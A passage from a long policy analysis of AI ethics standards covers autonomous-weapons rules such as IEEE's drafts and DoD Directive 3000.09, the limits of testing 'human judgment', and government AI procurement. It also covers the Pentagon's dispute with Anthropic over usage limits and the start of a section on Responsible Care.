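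Refusing to write a standard could have more effect in Europe than it did at the IETF. If CEN and CENELEC declined to write one for remote face recognition, makers of the technology could not assess their own products and would have to pay an outside assessor until the Commission stepped in. This would burden them more than losing an endorsement would, but it would not ban the technology. So far the two bodies have accepted the Commission's requests.

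EFF's defeat is the least encouraging precedent for anyone who wants to control how a technology is used after its sale. EFF asked the companies behind the specification to promise not to use it in a certain way, but did not ask W3C to change the specification itself. W3C treated the request as a matter of public policy, outside the remit of a technical body. A proposal that a standard for object-tracking software should apply only if the buyer keeps the software out of weapons would probably get the same answer.

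## What standards do and do not say about autonomous weapons

Software that tracks pallets through a warehouse can also track a person from a drone, but EU law treats the two uses differently. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army may also build a civilian tracker into a weapon without following the Act.

EU legislators explained the exclusion in the Act's preamble. Defence policy belongs largely to the member states, and legislators considered public international law a better framework for the use of lethal force. This explanation is less reassuring because international law has no specific rule on autonomous weapon systems. The general laws of war apply to these weapons, but no treaty limits how much of the decision to attack can be left to a machine.

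The harmonised standards that JTC 21 is writing therefore have no legal effect on weapons. Voluntary standards can cover weapons, but arms manufacturers are free to ignore them. A manufacturer could follow IEEE 7000, for example, and the advice in BS 8611 against robots designed mainly to kill or harm people plainly applies to its products.

### The ban in IEEE's first draft

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), written by volunteers, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", a phrase from arms-control debates. By this it means that a commander must be present, know what is happening on the ground and control each direct attack. The chapter, "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems", describes designing an autonomous weapon for use against people as unethical. It says a weapon aimed at people should leave the critical functions to a human operator,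 for example through a hardware lock that prevents it from firing without approval.

They accepted defensive systems that target objects. Phalanx and Iron Dome, for instance, shoot down incoming missiles and shells within seconds, so an operator has little to decide except when to switch the system off.

Several of the chapter's proposals are practical enough to go into a standard:

- The weapon keeps a log of who authorised it to fire, in equipment that nobody can tamper with.
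- The part that requires human approval shares hardware with the rest of the weapon, so that nobody can easily remove it later.
- Markings on the weapon and in its software identify whoever deployed it.
- Designers consider limits on ammunition, and "circuit breakers" to stop two opposing systems from escalating a fight.

The volunteers also complained that no standards existed for verifying that an autonomous weapon meets legal and ethical requirements. They proposed "a comprehensive suite of verification and validation protocols", with humanitarian organisations helping to write the technical requirements.

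This proposal fits awkwardly with the ban, since people test a weapon because somebody may want to use it. The same chapter warned that legitimising autonomous weapons would set dangerous precedents, and official tests could legitimise them. The volunteers could answer that defensive systems need testing too, and that a ban on weapons without human control is hard to enforce unless inspectors can recognise such weapons.

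IEEE kept the chapter in its second draft of December 2017, but the first edition, published in 2019, has no chapter on weapons. IEEE's only call for a ban therefore appeared in drafts for public comment. A separate expert group under IEEE SA took up the subject, which may explain the omission. A large engineering association can also agree more easily on a book that does not condemn the work of its members at arms companies.

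### The 2024 white paper

In 2021, the expert group published an analysis of the ethical and technical challenges of autonomous weapons. Its authors included Amandeep Gill, an Indian diplomat who had chaired the UN talks on these weapons, and Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University. Two others, Ashley Llorens and Heather Roff, had worked at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory that does research for the US military.

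A successor, the Research Group on Issues of Autonomy and AI in Defense Systems, wrote IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a 63-page white paper. Ariel Conn, who heads the group, has a civilian background. According to *Ariel Conn*, a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA, she founded a nonprofit consultancy and has given statements on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

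The white paper has a more modest aim than the 2016 chapter. The group wanted to identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements, inform ethical discussion and determine which people are responsible at each point in a system's life. It divides that life into nine stages, which can overlap. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark later used the same stages to organise advice from 49 specialists in the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026). Their toolkit gives a good idea of the decisions involved:

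| Stage in the IEEE framework | Decisions and tasks in the toolkit |
|---|---|
| Before development | Decide whether to use such a system at all, where, against what, and at what risk |
| Research and development | Record gaps in the training data; design a display that shows when the system is failing |
| Procurement | Ask users how much human intervention the system needs |
| Testing and evaluation | Measure performance in varied scenarios, with independent audits of the seller's claims |
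| Education, training and human-system integration | Teach operators to question what the system tells them |
| Political and strategic considerations | Take account of the risk that the system escalates a conflict |
| Operational command, and tactical employment (two stages) | Keep the system to the circumstances planned for it; log how people chose targets |
| Review, reuse or retirement | Compare results with the original risk assessment; retest after updates |

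The framework's main strength is that it shifts attention from the soldier who presses the button to earlier decisions. If a development team trained a recognition system on too few images of farmers carrying tools, an operator with four seconds to look at a screen will struggle to catch the resulting errors. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) makes the same point about the planning stage, where organisations set acceptable risks and divide tasks between people and machines long before anyone writes code. At that stage they should also ask "should we use this system in the first place".

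However, a team can ask that question and answer yes. The 2016 volunteers answered it for one kind of weapon, while the 2024 framework helps people think about it.

*The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (Shanahan, 2025) lists almost the same nine stages as the framework, but for an unexpected purpose. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, recommends the approach to the Pentagon as a way to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, including lethal ones, before China or Russia gains an advantage. He also wants much stricter testing, so he is not misusing the framework. People who disagree about whether to build these weapons can therefore use the same list of stages.

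IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* is a white paper, not a standard, so it did not need the approval of a balloting group. In September 2025, its web page listed no standard from the research group and no active project to write one. IEEE does work on defence in other areas. It has a standard on systems engineering for defence programmes, IEEE 15288.1, and a project on technical reviews and audits for them. Defence buyers and suppliers can agree on when to hold a design review even if they disagree about whom a machine may kill.

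### Rules that armed forces write for themselves

Armed forces have more detailed rules than the civilian bodies, and they can order their own staff to follow them.

| Rule | Status | Who decides whether a system is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Issued in 2012, revised in January 2023 | Senior Pentagon officials |
| US standard MIL-STD-882E | Issued in 2012, amended in 2023 | An official whose rank depends on the risk |
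| Britain's JSP 936 | Version 1.1 took effect in November 2024 | The Ministry of Defence |
| NATO's responsible-AI certification | Planned for the end of 2023; NATO was still planning a shared testing system in July 2024 | Not settled |

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Developers must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive bans no type of weapon, but senior officials must review a proposed system before formal development and again before the military fields it. Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in an urgent case.

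Shanahan would use the two reviews to set each system's operating limits and the controls it needs. He would also bar commanders from using an advanced AI weapon for the first time in combat, and he stresses that they must know whether they can recall or disable it after launch. These rules are demanding, but the reviewers belong to the same department that wants the weapon, and outsiders seldom learn what the reviewers rejected.

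MIL-STD-882E is the Pentagon's standard for system safety. It requires engineers to list hazards, rate each by severity and probability, and either reduce the risk or ask an official to accept it. A programme manager can accept a low risk, but a high risk needs approval from a senior acquisition executive. The standard requires the most thorough analysis and testing for software that controls a dangerous function with no chance for anyone to intervene.

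Applying this mature engineering standard would catch many faults in an autonomous weapon, but it defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. Under that definition, a drone exploding on the launch rail and killing its crew is a mishap, but a drone killing its intended target is not. The standard gives no guidance on whether that person should have been targeted. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on how defence engineers understand risk, cites a system-safety standard alongside the ISO/IEC edition of IEEE 7000, so at least some specialists now consult both kinds of document.

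Britain also prefers procedures to prohibitions. In the UK government's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence did not rule out AI in weapons. It argued that early limits on its own work would be arbitrary and soon out of date, and that safe results should come from processes across the whole of defence. It required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but counted setting a weapon's parameters in advance as a form of involvement. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) turns the policy into instructions on governance, safety and assurance, which require the ministry's AI to comply with the law and follow five principles, including human centricity and reliability.

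NATO came closest to proposing a certificate. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which allied defence ministers set up in 2022, began work on a certification standard meant to help companies and governments show that their AI projects respect international law and NATO's values. A common certificate would spare suppliers from proving the same thing to each of 32 governments. It would also be valuable in marketing, so its credibility would depend largely on whether the board ever refused to issue one.

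Australia has the clearest link to civilian ethics standards. According to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021), a method developed by Australian defence researchers closely matches IEEE 7000. Project teams work through a checklist and enter ethical risks in a matrix, as they already do for technical risks. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes how the method was used on Athena AI, a system that helps soldiers make targeting decisions. The developers built displays that show the likely blast damage and the AI's level of confidence. They also started on legal questions early, whereas reviews of a new weapon's legality typically come late in the purchase. The case study shows that a weapons project can follow such a method and produce useful features, although the team did not have to decide whether the product should exist.

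### Can an inspector check human judgment?

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" makes a good test of what standards can do, because a real military policy depends on it. Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that circles over an area, flags people it takes for combatants and asks an operator to approve each attack. A drafter could try to turn the phrase into requirements like these:

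| Part of the phrase | Possible requirement | What an inspector could establish |
|---|---|---|
| "human" | A named and trained person approves each attack | Whether the log contains a name and a time |
| "judgment" | In a trial, operators refuse at least 90 of 100 false targets | The score in the trial |
| "over the use of force" | Each approval covers one target and lapses after 30 seconds | Whether the weapon asks again |
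| "appropriate levels" | None that would suit every weapon | Nothing |

The log is the easiest part and the least informative, because it proves only that someone pressed a button. The AutoPractices Project distinguishes real from nominal human agency, and defines real agency as the capacity to understand what a system will do, decide in time and act in a way that affects it. An operator who approved 200 attacks in a shift, spending four seconds on each, would leave a complete log even if they lacked this capacity.

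A trial with false targets comes much closer to testing judgment, but the result is hard to interpret. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) ask what a recognition rate of 96 per cent means. Suppose it means that the drone flags 96 per cent of combatants and wrongly flags 4 per cent of civilians. Suppose the operator then approves every flagged combatant and rejects nine in ten of the wrongly flagged civilians.

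| Per 10,000 people in view | Town with 100 combatants | Front line with 5,000 combatants |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged and approved | 96 | 4,800 |
| Civilians flagged | 396 | 200 |
| Civilians flagged and approved | 40 | 20 |
| Share of approved attacks aimed at civilians | 29% | 0.4% |

The drone and the operator perform equally well on the front line and in the town. But about one approved attack in 240 would be aimed at a civilian on the front line, compared with more than one in four in the town. A certificate from the test range would be true but almost useless to the commander in the town. The drafter could require a separate limit for each setting, but somebody would have to forecast how many combatants are in the town, and an enemy has good reason to make that forecast wrong.

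The 30-second limit is easy to test but hard to justify. IEEE's 2016 chapter treats a delay of less than a second between the request and the approval as usually acceptable, but leaves open whether several minutes would be, since a child could walk into view in that time. It also notes that people often don't specify whether an approval covers one shot or a whole pursuit. For missile defence, a minimum time to think would make the weapon useless, and few people object to a machine shooting down a shell.

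It is unclear whether a person must approve each target. The United States told UN experts in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. On that reading, a commander can exercise judgment by choosing when and where to launch a drone that then finds its own targets. An inspector would then have to check something other than target approval, such as whether the drone stays inside its area and stops on time. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. A laboratory could test the area limit by jamming the drone's navigation a hundred times and counting how often it strays.

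An inspector could check quite a lot, including the log, the display, the boundary and the operators' score. "Appropriate" is harder to check because it depends on a decision about how many people an army may kill by mistake, and for what gain. The laws of war don't set a figure either. They forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, and a commander must judge this case by case.

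Researchers who have tried to turn such policies into engineering requirements reach a similar limit. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) catalogued the categories of risk to consider before handing a decision to a machine, and called this "a first step". A European Defence Agency case study of an armed drone lists the people with a stake in the design, from the operator and commander to civilians near the target. It recommends involving many stakeholders throughout the design, much as IEEE 7000 does. This works for a care home, where the residents can attend a workshop, but designers will not invite the people a drone is meant to kill, who have as much at stake as anyone.

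### Assess the capabilities or ban the weapon

Conn and colleagues think autonomous weapons are the wrong category to debate. Governments usually classify weapons by what they fire, how they deliver it or what they are for, and autonomy can be added to almost any of them. Some autonomous functions, such as planning a robot's path, worry hardly anyone, but others worry people a great deal even in systems that are not autonomous weapons. For example, software that only recommends targets leaves a person in charge but could still lead to many more civilian deaths, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

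One proposal is a public database of autonomous capabilities that lists each one's uses, programming techniques and known risks. Developers would also keep a longer record for each system, with the risks and the people responsible at each stage. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where crash investigators look for failures in design and maintenance as well as in the cockpit. In a worked example on face recognition, the questions include whether the system can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering. This question is much better suited to laboratory testing than whether the weapon is "autonomous", and it could be turned into a performance standard.

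All three have relevant experience. Conn has done work for IEEE, Zena Assaad is a fellow of the Australian Army Research Centre who studies how to certify autonomous systems, and Catherine Tessier works at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and sits on France's Defence Ethics Committee. An obvious weakness of their proposal, which they acknowledge, is that the record for an individual weapon would probably stay confidential. The public could look up the risks of face recognition in general but could not find out which army had accepted them.

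Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban and helped found the coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control would violate the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The laws of war refer to both in the Martens Clause, which protects people where no specific treaty does. In a later report, Human Rights Watch adds that such weapons would have serious difficulty meeting the conditions that human rights law sets for lethal force, including that it be a last resort. Better test scores would answer some of these objections, such as doubts about whether the technology can tell when force is necessary, but not the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

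Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. It wants all other autonomous weapons to be used under human supervision, with limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks.

Conn and her colleagues are right that autonomy does not define a class of weapon, but this is a weaker argument against a ban than it appears. Governments have already banned a weapon by its function. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines covers any mine designed to explode when a person is present, comes near or touches it, and governments did not have to agree on the explosive or the casing. Governments could use a database of capabilities in the same way. The worked example separates recognising one particular person from attacking everyone with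 a given characteristic, such as wearing glasses, and a treaty could prohibit the second by name.

Critics also object that a technical standard for a weapon presupposes that the weapon is acceptable. Once there is a test for human judgment, a manufacturer can advertise that its drone passed. Defenders can point out that the proposed record includes the question of why anyone should design and use the system, and that the IEEE framework begins before development. But requiring designers to record their reasons does not rule out any reason as insufficient. The objection is strongest for weapons that target people, where the dispute is about the use itself. It has little force for missile defence, where almost everyone accepts the purpose and a test that caught a faulty system would save lives.

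### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under a convention on conventional weapons. The talks use a much stricter form of consensus than standards bodies do, since one state can block a decision. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 governments agreed to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. One diplomat from a country that favours new laws called the result "disappointing" but said it could have been much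 worse.

If the talks produce a treaty, standards could make parts of it work. Most of the limits the Red Cross wants are quantities, and two countries will measure them differently unless they share a method. A standard could specify how to test whether a weapon stays within its area, or how often its behaviour may depart from a prediction before it counts as unpredictable. It could also set a common format for one of the proposals in IEEE's 2016 chapter, a tamper-proof record of who authorised an attack. After a disputed strike, a government could then give investigators a record they know how to read.

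Such a record would help an honest government more than it would expose a dishonest one, because a dishonest government could refuse to hand it over. Software makes checking even harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but an overnight update could remove the request for human approval from a thousand drones without changing how they look. This is why the 2016 volunteers wanted the approval step built into the hardware. A standard could require that if the states that buy the drones agreed to it.

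A standards body could not decide which people a machine may target, and it would probably be too slow to help the negotiators. IEEE 7000 took almost five years to write, and the experts in Geneva have two years. The EU has already postponed its obligations for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were late. If a treaty left the meaning of human control to a technical committee, any government that dislikes the treaty would have a similar reason to wait. It would also have a seat on the committee through its national standards body.

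## Whether governments write ethical standards into their purchasing

A government can make a voluntary standard binding on its suppliers by writing it into a purchase contract. How much this constrains a supplier depends on whether the tender only mentions the standard, the contract requires it, or someone also checks that the supplier complies.

Suppose a city wants software that picks out benefit claims for fraud investigation, and would like the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its tender offers 5 points out of 100 for the certificate. Price counts for 40: the cheapest bid gets all 40, and a dearer bid gets a share equal to the cheapest price divided by its own. If two bids are otherwise equal and the uncertified supplier is cheaper, the certified one wins only if:

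40 × (lower price / higher price) + 5 > 40

The lower price must therefore be more than 87.5 per cent of the higher one, so a supplier willing to undercut its rival by 13 per cent can ignore the standard.

If the contract requires the certificate, a supplier cannot make up for lacking it with a lower price, and the city can withhold payment or end the contract when the certificate lapses. Public buyers in the EU that name a standard must also accept equivalent evidence. But the city will learn of a breach only if it checks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the supplier runs its business, so a city that wants to know how many honest claimants the software flags has to test the software on cases whose outcome it already knows.

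### The American preference for consensus standards

The Pentagon used to rely largely on its own specifications when buying. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, an internal team made 24 recommendations in April 1994 for relying on commercial products and practices instead, and the defense secretary, William Perry, accepted its report that June. In his memorandum, *Specifications & Standards* (Department of Defense, 1994), Perry argued that the Pentagon needed more access to "commercial state-of-the-art technology". Officials were to describe the performance they wanted or use a commercial standard, and they needed a waiver to use a military specification.

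Congress applied a similar preference to the whole federal government in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. Agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of their own, unless this would be illegal or impractical. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to apply the law in Circular A-119. The law's definition of a technical standard includes management practices, so ISO/IEC 42001 could qualify.

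However, the preference applies only once an agency has decided it needs a standard on some subject. An agency that buys hiring software and sets no fairness requirements has not broken the rule.

### A standard for the buyer

The IEEE has tried to influence government purchasing with a standard for buyers, IEEE 3119. It published the 177-page standard on 23 May 2025 and sells it for $172 (IEEE, 2025). IEEE's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* argues that traditional government purchasing no longer suits technology that can affect people's rights, liberties and safety. Waters and Miller, who led the working group, add that officials owe the public a duty of care when they buy such systems, and that citizens often have no remedy when an automated decision goes wrong.

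The project grew out of *Ethically Aligned Design* and called for a participatory approach to purchasing, according to StandICT.eu's *Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Systems*. The IEEE abstract lists five steps, with methods for identifying, ranking and reducing risks along the way. For the city's fraud software, they might work out like this:

| Step | What the city does | What the supplier does |
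|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Asks whether software is the right answer to fraud, and whom it could harm | Nothing yet |
| Solicitation preparation | Turns the main risks into questions and requirements in the tender | Decides whether to bid |
| Vendor and solution evaluation | Compares the answers and tries the software on old claims | Explains its training data and error rates |
| Contract negotiation | Sets limits on errors, rights to inspect and penalties | Accepts the terms or bargains |
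| Contract monitoring | Checks every quarter how many honest claimants the software flagged | Hands over logs and announces updates |

IEEE 3119 is a process standard, and the buyer does most of the work. The supplier has to meet only the requirements written into the contract. A city could complete every step and still accept a high error rate, or find that a large supplier will not change its terms for a small customer.

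The standard does have one advantage over IEEE 7000, which lets a developer's management overrule an ethics team that opposes a project. If a city decides during problem definition not to buy fraud software, the software will not flag any claimants there.

There is little evidence that governments use IEEE 3119. IEEE runs a course that teaches buyers to use the standard to judge whether a product is safe, explainable and fit for purpose, but this shows only that IEEE expects demand. No government is known to require the standard across its purchasing. The standard was only eighteen months old in late 2026, and public bodies change their purchasing rules slowly.

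### What civilian rules require

American civilian agencies follow AI rules that OMB wrote itself. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely decide whether someone gets a benefit. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, keep human oversight and give people a way to appeal. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, requires contracts that let the agency do all this. These duties resemble the requirements of an ethics standard, and they bind the agency. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive them, and a later administration can withdraw them.

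In December 2025 OMB added a requirement, based on the administration's own values, that contracts for large language models commit the supplier to "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Neutrality will be no easier to measure than fairness, since people who disagree about politics also disagree about which answers are neutral. Governments are evidently willing to write contested values into contracts when they choose the values themselves.

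In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for federal agencies, tried to go further with a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the clause would have required suppliers to license their AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden their own safety policies. The firm gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for the AI developer behind the tool, although it had no power to negotiate with that developer.

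In June, GSA issued a revised clause that concentrates on protecting government data in language models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision pulls back from the sweeping licence. Suppliers would also get written notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ended a contract. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

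European buyers have a more protective text, but it is voluntary. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model contract clauses for AI, which it updated in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, commits the supplier to most of the AI Act's requirements, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. A lighter version covers other systems. The clauses have become more useful since the EU postponed its high-risk duties, because a city that attaches them today can hold a supplier of hiring software to these commitments well before the law requires the same things in December 2027.

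Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments buy as well as those they build. A department must complete an impact assessment and publish the result, and a human must make the final decision when the impact is high. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test it. A supplier that refuses to let anyone examine its product therefore cannot properly sell it for these uses, even if it holds certificates.

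The contents of individual tenders are harder to establish. No well-known public contract makes IEEE 7000 a condition of the sale. ISO/IEC 42001 is a likelier candidate because public buyers already ask for ISO certificates on quality and information security. The AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US government's standards agency, NIST, wrote with wide consultation, is also likelier. Some buyers probably mention one or the other, but nobody seems to have counted how many do or how many check that suppliers comply, and many contracts are confidential. The rules that officials must follow in every purchase are better evidence. In the United States, the EU and Canada, governments have mostly written their own requirements instead of adopting an ethics standard.

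### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has moved in the opposite direction from Canada. Its AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), requires it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the part of a supplier's terms that lists what customers may not do. Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

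The strategy sets two "primary" criteria for buying models. Suppliers should be able to deliver their latest model within 30 days of its public release, and models should do well on new benchmarks for "objectivity". The strategy does not name any standard from IEEE, ISO or NIST. It does call for technical standards for secure data centres and for open interfaces that let the Pentagon swap one supplier's component for another's, so Hegseth had no general objection to standards.

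He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. If an official had written IEEE 7000 into Pentagon policy, the board could have waived it. The strategy openly accepts this kind of risk because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (models that do not reliably do what people intend).

In June 2026 President Trump extended the policy to intelligence and other national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of AI that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

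NSPM-11 also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, keeps commanders accountable, and bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. It also gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standardised test methods. Like the strategy, the memorandum names no IEEE, ISO or NIST standard. Some of the test methods may be classified, which would prevent outsiders from judging how demanding they are.

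Perry based his reform on the assumption that the Pentagon would gain from buying more like a commercial customer. Commercial customers of AI companies normally accept a usage policy. The Pentagon still wants the commercial product, but without accepting the usage policy.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two limits from its usage policy for defence and intelligence work, which prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the company's history with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy already allowed offensive cyber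 operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

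The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had deployed it. In the terms of the city's tender, Anthropic relied on a requirement it could not verify.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, since Hegseth was treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations as a supply chain risk followed in March.

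Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation under the older law was "arbitrary and capricious". The court held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these wider penalties.

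A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and upheld the exclusion of Claude on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that continuing to use Claude posed a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

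On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

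### The case for leaving limits to government

Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to gain "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said those decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Unlike Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a president who misuses a weapon can be voted out of office.

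Letting suppliers set limits also raises practical problems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that its leaders had suggested the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. An army that buys from six AI companies could also end up with six sets of rules, each of which the supplier could change.

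Much of this is persuasive. Critics make the same objection to JTC 21, and it would apply to a consensus standard almost as much as to a company's policy.

But the argument supports limits set by elected officials more than it supports no limits beyond existing law. "Any lawful use" works well where legislators have already decided what is acceptable. Where the law has gaps or is out of date, as Amodei says it is on AI surveillance, the executive branch, which is also the customer, gets to decide. Congress could fix this with a statute, and the new limit would automatically apply to contracts that permit only lawful uses.

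The argument also does not show that a supplier must sell. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and kept full control over its operations.

### Where a standard might have mattered

Nothing in the district court's account of the negotiations suggests that either side proposed a consensus standard. The two sides exchanged draft contract language for three months and argued about the company's policy and the law.

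A standard could have helped with the limit on autonomous warfare, because Amodei objected partly that Claude was not reliable enough, and people can test reliability. If there had been an agreed way to measure how often a model mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the contract could have lifted the restriction once Claude reached a certain score. The two sides would still have had to agree on the score, and no civilian body has published such a test. A better score would have made the problem worse for the other limit, on mass surveillance, because Amodei objected to the use itself.

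Suppliers might also use a standard to hold a common position. A company that refuses a use on its own loses the contract to a rival, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its place as a supplier. If every large developer followed a standard that ruled out the same uses, the Pentagon could not turn to another large developer for them. But this would make the democratic objection much stronger, because a group of companies would be dictating terms to an elected government. Under NSPM-11, any company that repeatedly insisted on such a standard could also risk its existing contracts.

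So far, governments have strengthened ethical requirements mainly by writing their own, as Canada and OMB did. They have largely ignored those from consensus bodies, and the Pentagon has set out to remove limits that suppliers added. This is not because they can't enforce standards. Before the dispute, the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a top-secret clearance. Claude also passed FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks cloud services against security controls published by NIST. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it.

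In security, the American government requires a specific standard and pays people to verify compliance. Unlike a wrongful fraud flag, which harms someone else, a leak of military data harms the government directly.

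## Whether adopting a standard changes what organisations and AI systems do

Factories offer better evidence than software companies on what happens after a firm adopts a voluntary standard. Since 1987, large industrial plants in the United States have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. Researchers can therefore compare plants whose owners adopted an environmental standard with plants whose owners did not. Two schemes they have studied closely, Responsible Care and ISO 14001, consist mainly of procedures, as most ethical standards for AI do.

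### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a self-regulation scheme, in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether a scheme with almost no enforcement could improve its members' behaviour.

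Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on emissions. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in principle satisfy by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

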